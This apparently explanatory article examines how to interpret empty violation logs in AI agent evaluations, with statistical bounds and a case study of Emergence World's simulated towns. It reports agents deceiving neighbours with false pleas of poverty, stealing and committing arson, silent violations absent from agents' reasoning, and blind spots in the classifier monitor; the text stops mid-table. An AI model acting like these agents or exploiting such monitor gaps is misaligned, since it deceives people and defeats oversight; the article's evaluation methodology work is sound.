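# When No Violations Are Recorded: Telling Safe Agents from Missed, Deterred or Inactive Ones

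## Why an empty violation record is ambiguous

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions by itself, such as sending messages, running code, spending money or moving a character through a simulated world. Evaluators run agents in test environments, often many at a time, and count how often they break stated rules, such as a ban on theft in a simulated town or on reading files outside an agent's own folder. A recorded violation is a breach that a recorder detected and that ended up in the data the evaluator counts. The recorder can be a script, a second language model that reads transcripts, a human reviewer, or the agents themselves if they can report one another.

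An empty violation record, like that of one simulated town in Akkil and colleagues' *Emergence World* (2026), could have any of four explanations. The agents may have had chances to break the rules and chosen not to. They may have broken rules without the violations being recorded, which is under-detection. Exploration may have been chilled, meaning that punishment or the expectation of it led agents to stop trying whole classes of action, so nobody observed how they would act without the threat. Or the agents may have done so little that they had almost no opportunities to break a rule.

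More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they lead to different forecasts. Safe agents will probably keep behaving well. Deterred agents may start committing violations when the punishment stops, and inactive agents may start when someone gives them work. Agents whose violations are missed are already committing them.

Medical researchers face the same ambiguity in drug trials that report no side effects. When a trial reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who pool such trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. These questions also apply to AI agents, where they address under-detection and part of the inactivity problem. They don't address chilled exploration, because the threat of punishment has no effect on whether a drug causes side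 effects.

### From opportunity to record

A violation has to pass through several stages before it shows up in a count:

recorded violations ≈ opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × detection rate × chance that a detected violation enters the record

An opportunity is a moment when an agent could have broken the rule, and an attempt is an action aimed at a violation, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a population has 1,000 opportunities and attempts a violation at 2% of them, or 20 times. If half the attempts succeed, there are ten real violations. If the recorder catches 10% of those and 90% of its catches reach the data, the evaluator should expect 0.9 recorded violations. The log will then be empty about 40% of the time, even though ten violations occurred.

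If any factor is zero, the record will be empty. Inactivity lowers the first factor, and under-detection lowers the last two. Good conduct and chilled exploration both lower the second, the chance of an attempt. They are hard to tell apart in a log because in both cases the agent had an opportunity and made no attempt.

The third factor accounts for incompetence. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay inside the boundaries of an assignment when the goal lies beyond them. The benchmark places a success flag, a string of text, where an agent can reach it only by crossing the boundary, and a rule-based verifier checks whether the agent's submitted work contains the flag. One weak model, trinity-large-thinking, almost never handed in a flag, so its violation rate by that measure was near zero. A judge that separately classified the agents' runs found 16 in which the same model had crossed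 the boundary without handing in a flag. If the rule forbids crossing the boundary at all, those 16 runs are violations that the verifier missed.

Two numbers describe how good a recorder is. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the recorder catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent actions that it records as violations. A detection rate is always measured against some better source. In *ScopeBench*, the verifier and the judge together identified 558 violating runs. The verifier alone had missed 331 of them, so its detection rate was 227 in 558, or 41%. In 46 of the 331 runs, the flag appeared in the agent's tool output, which proves the violation. The other 285 depend on the judge's reading. If the judge were wrong about all 285, the verifier's detection rate would be 83%.

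A recorder's false-positive rate also affects how to interpret an empty log. Suppose a recorder wrongly flags one innocent action in a thousand. Over 10,000 innocent actions, it should raise about ten false alarms, and the chance of it raising none is about 1 in 22,000. If the log is empty anyway, an evaluator should first check that the recorder was on, unless somebody removes false alarms before they reach the data.

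### What a run of clean trials can bound

The rule of three is statisticians' standard way to judge how much a run of zeros establishes. After n trials without an event, one can say with 95% confidence that the event's rate is at most about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. Later authors usually cite James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

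If each trial independently has a chance p of producing the event, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the p at which this chance falls to 5% as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher p, the chance of a clean run is below 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to 3/n for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule for n above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had begun to claim zero mortality, or even zero complications, in their own series of keyhole operations.

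An example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand shows that a clean record may be weak evidence of safety. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000. A new agent is then reported to have caused no reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent had the same risk as the old one, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would still be more than 75%.

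The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses it for tests that feed a model a fixed set of hostile prompts and count the harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound falls to 0.14%. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish this bound instead of the bare zero.

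An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter became the first child to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, but the test had never given a false positive. Using the rule-of-three bound for that rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%, while using a rate based on everything they knew about the test put it at 5.3%. The bound was higher than the informed estimate, so it made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes the worst about a recorder's false-alarm rate can too easily dismiss the first flag after a long clean run.

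All of this assumes that an episode with no recorded violation had none. If violations occur with probability p per episode and the recorder catches a share d of them, the probability of recording a violation in an episode is p × d. The rule of three then bounds p × d at 3/n, so the bound on the violation rate p is 3/(nd). For 200 episodes with no recorded violations, that bound is 1.5% if the recorder is perfect and 15% if it catches one violation in ten. As d approaches zero, the bound rises past 100% and no longer limits the violation rate.

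Inactivity reduces n, the number of relevant trials. If only 40 of the 200 episodes contained any opportunity to break the rule, the evaluator has only 40 trials of how the agents behave when they have one, and the upper bound on their violation rate in such episodes is 7.5% even with perfect detection. The original 1.5% bound still holds for episodes like the ones in the test, but applying it to a deployment where opportunities are frequent would be misleading. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on cases drawn from one distribution places no limit on the harm rate under another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Chilled exploration is an instance of this, because the bound covers agents under threat of punishment, and extending it to agents without that threat would require a separate argument.

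Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how many violations could have gone unrecorded in a particular log, whatever the underlying rate. If V violations took place and the recorder catches each one independently with probability d, it misses all of them with probability (1 − d)^V. That probability falls to 5% when V = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − d), regardless of the log's length. Rounded down, V is 1 at d = 0.9, 4 at d = 0.5 and 28 at d = 0.1.

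*The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (2026) derives the same bound for physics simulations in which a program checks a random 5% of the steps. If it detects no violations in 1,200 steps, the bound is 58 violations, or 4.8% of the steps. (The corrected rule of three gives nearly the same result, 3/(1,200 × 0.05) = 5%.) The paper also proves that the bound holds at every moment until a violation is detected, so an evaluator can check the log as often as she likes without invalidating the guarantee. In ecology, *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* uses the formula in reverse to calculate how many times a team must visit a site before it can conclude that no crocodiles live there. If the team has a 50% chance of spotting them on each visit, it needs five visits for 95% confidence.

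The calculation depends on d, which can't be estimated from an empty log and has to come from another source. Airport security agencies measure it by sending testers through checkpoints with planted weapons. Kaur asks AI laboratories for a positive control, meaning a model they know can do the harmful thing, and a measurement of how often the test brings out that behaviour. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but hardly ever publish the measured rate, and without it readers can't tell how strongly a clean result supports safety. Even with a measured rate, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula indicates if the model under evaluation recognises the test and behaves differently, while the control model did not.

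### How far a clean log should change one's mind

The probability of seeing no violations when some are present differs from the probability that some are present when none have been seen. *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, a search for a deadly fungus in wild North American amphibians, makes this distinction before reporting its results. Calculating the second probability from the first requires Bayes' theorem and a prior estimate of how likely violations are.

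An evaluator thinks a population of agents is equally likely to be safe, meaning it never violates, or to violate in 1% of episodes. She runs 200 episodes and records no violations. If there are no false alarms, a safe population always produces this result. A violating population produces it with probability (1 − 0.01d)^200, where d is the probability that a violation is recorded. This is 0.16 at d = 0.9 and 0.82 at d = 0.1. Because the two possibilities started out equally likely, the probability that the population is safe is now 1 divided by 1 plus that number, which is 86% at d = 0.9 but only 55% at d = 0.1.

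| Detection rate | Upper bound on violation rate after 200 clean episodes | Most violations that could be hidden | Probability that the population is safe, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 1 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 4 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 28 | 55% |

A clean log is evidence that an agent is safe whenever the recorder has some chance of catching a violation (d > 0), and the evidence is stronger when that chance is higher. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly true only at d = 0, where a clean log leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. Starting from even odds, the evaluator would need about 330 clean episodes to reach 95% confidence that the agent is safe at d = 0.9, and more than 2,900 at d = 0.1.

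How confident an evaluator should be after seeing an empty record depends as much on her starting belief as on the recorder. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, describe two islands where conservationists have put out poison bait for rats, covering all of one island but leaving large gaps on the other. Survey teams then search both islands equally hard and find no rats. Confidence that the rats are gone should be higher for the first island, although the survey records are identical. In their figures, a manager who starts at 50% confidence needs a search with a 90% chance of finding any survivors for a clean result to take her past 90%. One who starts at 80% needs only a 60% chance. For agents, the developer's safety training corresponds to the bait, and an evaluator with good grounds to trust that training may be more confident that the agent is safe after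 seeing the same empty log.

Rare violations are harder to rule out. If an unsafe population commits a violation in one episode per thousand, then even with the good recorder, 200 clean episodes raise the probability of "safe" only from 50% to 54%. Kaur's analysis shows the same decline for benchmarks: a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving none in 520 prompts. A better recorder helps little here, but more trials help, as do tests that make violations more likely in an unsafe population without making them more likely in a safe one. Kaur calculates that if an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as a clean run of about 4,400 ordinary prompts.

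Better detection cannot remove all of the ambiguity. A well-behaved population produces an empty log, and so does a chilled or inactive one. If each does so with near certainty, then by Bayes' theorem the log leaves the odds among them practically unchanged, however many episodes the evaluator runs. A recorder with d = 1 therefore rules out under-detection but leaves good behavior, chilling and inactivity as possible explanations.

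### Missing entries and false zeros

So far we have assumed that the recorder misses violations at random, each with the same probability. Real recorders seldom work that way, and the theory of missing data describes how they differ. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to be missing. His work led to three categories with confusing names, which van Buuren explains in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* using the example of a weighing scale.

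Data are missing completely at random when every data point has the same chance of being lost. Van Buuren's example is a weighing scale that runs out of batteries. In an agent log, a disk failure might wipe out one episode in ten regardless of what happened in it, or a reviewer might read a random tenth of the transcripts. The evaluator then has less data, but the loss doesn't bias the sample. If 20 transcripts drawn at random from 200 are all clean, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 14%, and she only needs to read more transcripts to lower it.

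Data are missing at random when the chance of loss depends only on things the analyst has observed. This is a weaker condition than the name suggests. Suppose a logger drops more entries when agents use a web browser than when they use a command line, but within each tool the losses are random. An evaluator who knows which tool each agent used can analyse the two groups separately and combine the results.

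In the remaining case, missing not at random, whether a data point is missing depends on the value it would have had, as when a scale fails more often under heavy objects. An agent that exceeds its permissions may also switch off the logging, which removes the entries the evaluator most needs. Evidence can also go missing in this way without any bad intent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 trials in which agents broke a rule, for instance by recommending a vendor that lacked the required certification. In 96% of them, the agent's written reasoning mentioned the rule. In the other 4%, the violation was silent. The agent cited only cost, quality or delivery, so a reviewer auditing its reasoning would find no sign of the violation. The share of violations that were silent did not follow the models' overall compliance either. Mistral Small ranked second for compliance but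 had the highest silent share, 7.4%. Missing 4% of violations matters little when thousands of others are visible, but if an agent's few violations were all silent, an audit of its reasoning would find none of them.

Rubin showed that a Bayesian analysis can ignore the missing-data process if the data are missing at random and the process has nothing to do with the quantity being estimated. Data missing not at random don't meet these conditions, and the evaluator can't detect this from the log because the evidence is in the missing part. Van Buuren suggests either finding out more about why the data are missing or running what-if analyses under several assumptions. The table above is a small what-if analysis, and if the evaluator can't tell which row applies to her recorder, she should report the range across the rows.

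A 0 in a stored column of violation counts can come from an episode that the recorder watched from start to finish, or from one in which the recorder crashed after a minute and software filled in the blank. The second 0 is really a missing value, but adding up the column treats it as a true zero. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) gives the example of burglary counts by postcode that come from insurance claims. Households without insurance, most of them poor, file no claims, so their burglaries enter the data as zeros. Many of these households cannot afford alarms either. A researcher who used the data to find out whether alarms work would wrongly count these homes as never burgled, and so would underestimate the effect of alarms.

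Basiri and Brunsdon suggest the zero-inflated Poisson model, which allows for both kinds of zero. It sets the probability of a zero at π + (1 − π)e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of real events and π is the chance that a unit reads zero because something excluded it from the count. An analyst can estimate both from a mixture of zeros and positive counts, but not from zeros alone. A log of only zeros perfectly fits a population that never violates (λ = 0), but it also fits a recorder that never worked (π = 1), whatever the true violation rate. An easy safeguard is to store, along with the count, when the recorder was running, which actions it examined, and how many opportunities for violations came up.

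### Correlated agents, correlated misses

The rule of three, the bound on hidden violations and the Bayesian example all treat the trials as independent, like separate coin tosses. Agents in a shared world are not independent, because they often run on the same model with nearly the same instructions, they talk to one another, and one unpunished theft may set off ten more. Two hundred agent-episodes can therefore provide much less evidence than 200 independent trials would.

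The usual correction for clustering is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation inside it, from 0 for independent members to 1 for identical ones. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose there are eight simulated towns with 25 agents each. At ρ = 0.1, a mild correlation, the design effect is 3.4, so the 200 agents count as about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1.5% to about 5%. If the agents in each town all behave alike, there are only eight independent trials, and the exact formula gives a bound of 31%. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into these formulas is a rough shortcut, and recommends models that represent the clustering directly. With either method, clustering makes a clean log more likely at any given violation rate, and therefore weaker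 as evidence.

Readers cannot always make the correction from published figures. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so outsiders cannot work out how often a user would have received one. Human testers can also inflate n, because a hundred messages from one expert, each shaped by the model's last reply, count as a single trial.

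The recorder's misses can also be correlated, which weakens the bound on hidden violations more than anything the agents do. The bound is small because its formula assumes that each further violation gives the recorder another independent chance to catch one. For example, a monitor might catch every theft but no fraud. If it is tested on equal numbers of each, its measured detection rate is 0.5, and the formula gives a bound of four hidden violations when the log is empty. But if the agents commit only fraud, the log will stay empty even after a thousand violations.

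## Emergence World: a simulated town with no recorded crimes

One of the simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran in spring 2026 comes close to that example. Ten AI agents lived there for 15 days without a recorded theft, punch or fire, and the press reported a society with no crime. From the tenth day on, agents also lied to their neighbours, mostly by claiming to have run out of money, but the crime count did not include lies.

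### The town and its rules

*Emergence World* is a platform for watching agents over weeks, whereas most tests of agents last minutes or hours. Each town has ten agents and more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. The clock and weather match New York City's, and the agents can read real news and search the internet. They act only by calling tools, of which there are more than 120, including tools for walking, speaking and voting. Many tools work only in particular places. For example, agents have to go to the town hall to vote.

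An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can win more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask a neighbour for credits, or steal them. Agents also need influence, which they restore by writing blog posts or getting proposals passed. The prompt, the instructions the model receives at every turn, lists punching, intimidating, hugging and kissing people as other ways to gain influence, then adds that physical violence is criminal.

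Emergence AI ran five towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources, and changed only the language model behind the agents. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

Several of the ten roles invite conflict. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is supposed to take what it can and trade in secrets. Kade's job is to take risks that other agents avoid, and Mira's is to run trust tests on the neighbours. Agents in these roles should cause some trouble unless the underlying model tends to avoid it.

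The agents could learn the rules from a constitution, the prompt and the tool descriptions. The prompt calls theft illegal and risky. The arson tool's description calls arson "an extreme criminal act" and reserves it for characters driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. The constitution's five founding articles cover amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and the economy, but none mentions theft or violence.

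Nobody enforced the town's rules. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs and found that an agent could report a crime to the police, but the report had no effect (*Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026). Emergence AI had planned it that way because one of its research questions was whether agents follow shared rules without enforcement.

### How the crime count reached zero

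The launch post for *Emergence World* reported 683 crimes in the Gemini town, with the count still rising when the run ended. The Grok town had 183 in about four days, by which time all its agents were dead. The Claude town had none. Angelo's *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), called Claude's town "a largely stable democratic society with zero crime". Gizmodo's wording, "zero crimes recorded", was more precise.

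The count is the number of successful calls to three tools, which agents use to punch, steal credits and set fire to buildings. An agent can commit one of these acts only by calling the matching tool, and the platform logs every call. Under-detection therefore can't explain the zero unless the logging failed, and the hundreds of crimes logged in other towns suggest that it worked. The count could still miss harmful acts that don't involve these tools.

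The crime counts leave out failed attempts. An agent can punch only someone who is close by, so a punch aimed at a neighbour who has just left doesn't count. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring harm, but an evaluator who wants to know what the agents are inclined to do would learn as much from a failed punch as from a successful one.

They also leave out intimidation, although the platform has a fourth tool for threatening other agents and its catalogue groups that tool with the other three. Emergence AI's public repository for *Emergence World* includes intimidation in its definition of the safety indicator, while the paper's definition omits it. Yet when the paper describes an episode in the mixed town, it counts one agent's threat among that agent's three violations. In the first experiment by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, which used only Grok agents, almost all of the crime was intimidation,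 so a count of only punches, thefts and fires would have missed most of it.

For the Claude town, a second check covers much of this gap. Emergence AI also had a language model read the logs and flag violations, including threats and failed attempts as well as completed crimes. This classifier flagged 29 actions in the Claude town and recorded 29 flags for deception, so it flagged no action for violence, theft or arson alone. The agents probably didn't threaten each other or attempt crimes and fail, although nobody measured how reliably the classifier detects threats.

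Two other zeros in the same study are uninformative. The first is for resource hoarding, a prohibited act that the classifier looked for but did not find in any of the five towns. *Emergence World* explains that the classifier could not reliably detect hoarding, because it saw only 50 actions at a time and hoarding builds up over days. The second is for bribery in the Claude town. The researchers counted a bribe only if one agent paid another, who then harmed the intended victim. The Claude town had no harmful acts of the kind they were counting, so its bribery count had to be zero, whatever its agents offered one another.

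### Pleading poverty

Lying, bribery and vote-buying take place in ordinary speech, so no special tool call reveals them. The researchers called these soft violations and looked for them in two steps.

The classifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns, in batches of 50, by whether a violation had occurred and of what kind. Its input included private diaries and to-do lists as well as conversations. The researchers then checked every deception flag against the platform's records: a ledger of credit transfers, the balances stored by the simulation software, the votes and the proposals. These records can serve as an independent check on agents' claims because no tool lets an agent alter them.

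| Town | Recorded crimes | Deception flags | Confirmed | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 29 | 18, plus 11 from declared experiments | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit found that 14 of the 81 flags were false alarms, some of which had marked honest agents as liars. One agent in the Gemini town complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The classifier flagged this complaint as a fabrication, but the ledger and the action log showed that Anvil had done both. Without the audit, a town where victims reported crimes would have looked more dishonest than one where they kept quiet.

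All 18 confirmed deceptions in the Claude town were of one type, which the researchers call false scarcity. An agent tells one neighbour after another that it has no credits left and will shut down unless somebody sends it one, when the ledger shows that it still has credits. The neighbours can't easily check, because their prompts show other agents' wealth only as a bracket.

An agent might make such a claim by mistake if a payment arrived after the software had assembled its prompt. The researchers considered this possibility. In their published example, from the Grok town, Mira announced that it was dying and needed one credit while it held about 15. It repeated the claim for too long for an outdated prompt to explain it, and it never used its credits to recharge.

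The figure behind "zero crime" counts stealing a credit from a neighbour but not getting it with a false story, though both would be crimes in most human legal systems. Angelo also listed deception among the acts that the town's laws prohibited.

The other 11 flags in the Claude town come from two experiments that the agents set up themselves. In one, Anvil asked Spark to publish a false claim on a blog or the town billboard so they could study how the others reacted. The agents had declared the experiments in advance, and the town had passed laws that rewarded testing claims in this way. The researchers didn't count these flags because they thought that whether an approved experiment can be a violation depends on how "violation" is defined. That is defensible, since psychologists also deceive their subjects under rules that allow it. But an evaluator worried about agents spreading false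 information would probably count all 11.

### Was it the most deceptive town?

*Emergence World* says that the Claude town had more confirmed deception than any other town. The raw counts are consistent with this, with 18 in the Claude town, 12 in the mixed town and five in the Gemini town, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

The classifier counts actions, so one lie sent to five neighbours produces five flags. The researchers estimate that the Claude town's 29 flags came from about six episodes. If each of the two experiments was one episode, that leaves about four episodes of fraud. The paper gives no episode counts for the other towns, so readers can't tell which town had the most separate lies.

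Agents also lived longer in some towns than in others, which gave them more time to deceive. Ten agents living for 15 days make 150 agent-days, so the Claude town had 0.12 confirmed deceptions per agent-day. The Grok town lasted only about four days, or 40 agent-days at most, so its four confirmed deceptions come to at least 0.10 per agent-day. These two rates are nearly equal, and the Gemini town's rate of about 0.03 is well below both. The researchers recommend comparing rates per action instead of raw counts.

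The documentation is inconsistent about whether the lies were violations. The launch post and the paper's description of the experiment both list deception among the explicit prohibitions, and the classifier's instructions treat it as a breach of the town's rules. But the paper also defines soft violations as acts that break no explicit rule. The published prompts and constitution fit this definition better, because they ban violence, theft and arson but not lying.

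If lying was against the rules, the town had at least 18 violations, and the reported count of zero crimes covers only some of the rules. Otherwise, the agents tried to cheat each other without breaking any rule on the crime list. In either case, an evaluator deciding whether to let such agents handle money would want to know about the attempted cheating.

### What the classifier could miss

The audit could remove false alarms but could not find lies the classifier had missed, so the figure of 18 is a minimum. Emergence AI acknowledges this and lists several weaknesses in the classifier.

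In the first case, the software entered "no violation" for all 50 actions in a batch whenever a call to the classifier failed. This happened to four batches from the Claude town, four from the Grok town and one from the Gemini town, so up to 450 actions were recorded as non-violations without being classified. According to the caption of the paper's daily table, however, every action was individually classified.

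For the Claude town, the missing actions are a small share of the total. Kade alone took 1,826 actions there, so if the others were about as active, 200 lost actions are roughly 1%. If the failures were random, the record probably lost very little. But one failed call could still erase a whole episode from a record that contains only about six, because an agent that sends the same plea to five neighbours does so in quick succession, and the copies are likely to land in the same batch. The failures also may not have been random, for example if the service was more likely to reject text about violence. The researchers know which batches failed, so they could run them again to see what was missed. Otherwise, the log should mark those batches as missing.

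The second weakness is the check on the classifier's detection rate. The researchers looked at every call to the punching, stealing and arson tools and found that the classifier had flagged them all, but its instructions had named those three tools as strong signs of a violation. Recognising a tool by name is much easier than recognising a lie. The paper acknowledges that the check covers only the hard categories, so the classifier's detection rate is known for theft but not for fraud.

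This check's perfect score is also hard to reconcile with the failed batches. Agents in the Grok town committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions. Its four failed batches held up to 200 actions, which at that rate would include about nine crimes, all stored as "no violation". If the batches were typical, the chance that they contained no crimes is less than one in 10,000. Most likely the check skipped the failed batches, in which case its score applies only to the actions that the classifier processed.

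Third, the classifier received at most the first 300 characters of an action's details, or about two sentences. Agents in the Claude town published 193 blog posts, and the platform rejects posts that are too short. A false claim in the third paragraph of a post would not have reached the classifier, and Anvil suggested blog posts as one place to put a false claim.

The classifier also had no access to the ledger, which made false scarcity hard to recognise. A false plea for money can be worded exactly like a true one, and the only difference is the agent's balance. The classifier could identify a false plea only if something else in the same batch of 50 actions revealed that balance. The Claude town had 36 false pleas if the classifier caught half of them, and 90 if it caught a fifth.

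The ledger could provide a better estimate. Someone could search the logs for every message in which an agent claims to have no credits, then look up its balance at that moment. This would find false pleas without relying on the classifier, and comparing them with the ones the classifier flagged would give its detection rate for this kind of lie. The researchers did something similar for other categories, comparing statements about the town with the database, and found three lies beyond the deceptions they had already confirmed. Two were in the mixed town and one was in the Gemini town, so the confirmed list was incomplete for at least those two towns.

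Finally, the judge and the agents in the Gemini town came from the same family of models. Gemini 2.5 Flash might be less likely to detect deception in text written by Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because the reasoning resembles its own. The researchers did not measure this effect, but the possibility makes the Gemini town's low figure, and the comparison with the Claude town, less trustworthy. It doesn't cast doubt on the Claude town's 18 deceptions, which the ledger confirmed.

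### Nine days without a flag

The paper also gives the number of flags for each date from March 29 to April 14, which is 17 dates for a run described as lasting 15 days. The Claude town had no flags in any category for the first nine dates. Its first two came on April 7, six more followed the next day, and the total had reached 29 by the last date.

A nine-day test, long by the standards of agent evaluation, would have found no crimes, threats or deception, and much of the evidence would have looked reassuring. By the ninth date, the classifier had already flagged 399 actions in the Gemini town.

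The bound from the previous section would not have helped. If each day counts as one trial, nine days without flags give an upper bound of 28% on the share of days with any flags. New flags then appeared on seven of the next eight dates. The formula assumes that the chance of a violation stays the same, but in this town it evidently rose.

The paper doesn't explain the change. Credits may have become scarcer, or agents may have learned that neighbours respond to pleas for help. The daily figures also don't separate the two declared experiments from the frauds, so the experiments may account for some of the rise. More detailed figures could show whether the frauds spread from one agent or several agents came up with the idea independently.

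The researchers found that the towns' crime figures diverged within the first week, and they suggest that evaluators might predict long-term outcomes from early observations. That seems plausible for crime, because the Grok and Gemini towns were violent from the first days and the Claude town never became violent. But deception in the Claude town started late, and there was no sign of it in the first week.

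### The case for good behavior

According to *Emergence World*, a low crime count under sustained pressure "suggests that the underlying model exhibits robust norm adherence". The results from the Claude town considerably support this reading for violence, theft and arson.

Inactivity is easy to rule out. All ten agents survived to the end. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, added 32 articles to the constitution and published 249 blog and billboard posts. At least three agents visited 88% of the buildings, and at least three used 72.6% of the 117 tools that have no criminal purpose. The agents met constantly, and whenever two of them stood close together, either could have punched or robbed the other.

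Kade, an agent in the Claude town, gives a sense of how many chances to break rules the agents there passed up. In the Grok town, the agent with the same role broke a rule in 3.6% of its actions. At that rate, Kade would have committed about 66 violations in its 1,826 actions. It committed none, although its instructions told it to take risks that nobody else would.

The voting record is less impressive than its size suggests, because agents voted in favour 98% of the time. Emergence AI classifies anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. The town's procedure may explain part of the high rate. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes, so the remaining agents often had no chance to object. But agents who approve everything are still active, so the votes rule out inactivity as the reason no crimes were recorded.

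Chilled exploration is harder to exclude. No agent in any of the towns received a penalty for a crime, so punishment can't have taught the Claude agents to behave, but they could still have expected it. The description of the punching tool warned of possible consequences, and that of the theft tool said that the victim and any bystanders would know who did it. Because nobody in the Claude town committed a crime, nobody there could discover that crimes went unpunished. The figure for tool use doesn't settle the question, since it leaves out the criminal tools, which a deterred agent would avoid. Emergence AI could test this by running the town again without the warnings, or by telling the agents truthfully that the police do nothing.

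The Grok and Gemini agents read the same warnings and committed hundreds of crimes, so the warnings alone don't keep a population peaceful. If they worked on Claude, it was because of some trait of Claude's, perhaps a disposition to obey rules or a greater sensitivity to the risk of getting caught. Those two traits would lead to different behavior if agents knew that nobody was watching.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that crime brought the offender nothing of value, which raises another doubt about how much temptation there was. This probably matters little for the Claude town, because an agent deciding whether to steal had only the tool's description to go on. The stated reward was up to ten credits, more than three times what each agent started with.

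It is less clear that the agents were under "sustained pressure". They had to earn credits to survive, and some had roles that called for confrontation, but none lived alongside agents that stole or committed arson. In the towns that were violent, many crimes were retaliation for earlier ones. The launch post reports that Claude agents in the mixed town committed a few crimes. The count of zero therefore describes how Claude agents treat other well-behaved Claude agents, and an evaluator who plans to deploy them among unfamiliar agents would need a different test.

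### One town, one run

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times but published figures for only one representative run of each. It reports that the general character of each town stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied. The Claude town is therefore unlikely to have been peaceful by luck, though the other Claude runs may have had some crimes.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their reconstruction three times with Grok agents and identical settings, and the number of crimes ranged from zero to 33. In the run with no crimes, at least six of the ten agents had died by the end. The reconstruction used a newer Grok model and had only 39 tools, and each run lasted three simulated days, so the range may differ in the original. Still, the results show that a model can produce a town with no crimes in one run and be violent in others.

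A single run is also weak statistical evidence, since the ten agents are correlated and may count as only one trial. After one town with no crimes, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next town has at least one crime is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. Three such towns would lower the bound to 63%. The contrast with the other models is better evidence, because the gap between zero and 683 recorded crimes is much larger than the variation in the reconstruction, and the general pattern recurred when Emergence AI repeated its runs.

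*Emergence World* does not claim to rank the models. The researchers chose cheaper versions because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and they warn that each company's most capable model might behave differently. The project's repository announces a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7. The paper also describes its definitions of crime and governance as imperfect proxies. The Claude town illustrates the problem best, because it was the most law-abiding of the five by one indicator and the most dishonest by the other.

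## Emergence World: a town that stopped acting and a town of mixed models

The town that ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had only two crimes, almost as few as the Claude town, but all ten of its agents died within seven days. According to the launch post for *Emergence World*, they died because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found in the released logs that agents ran out of energy while they still had credits they could have spent on recharging.

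### Two crimes and no votes

This town would rank second of the five for safety by crime count alone, but it looks very different from the Claude town on the other indicators.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Tools used by at least three agents | Buildings visited by at least three agents | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 72.6% | 88.2% | 249 |
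| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 21.4% | 23.5% | 12 |
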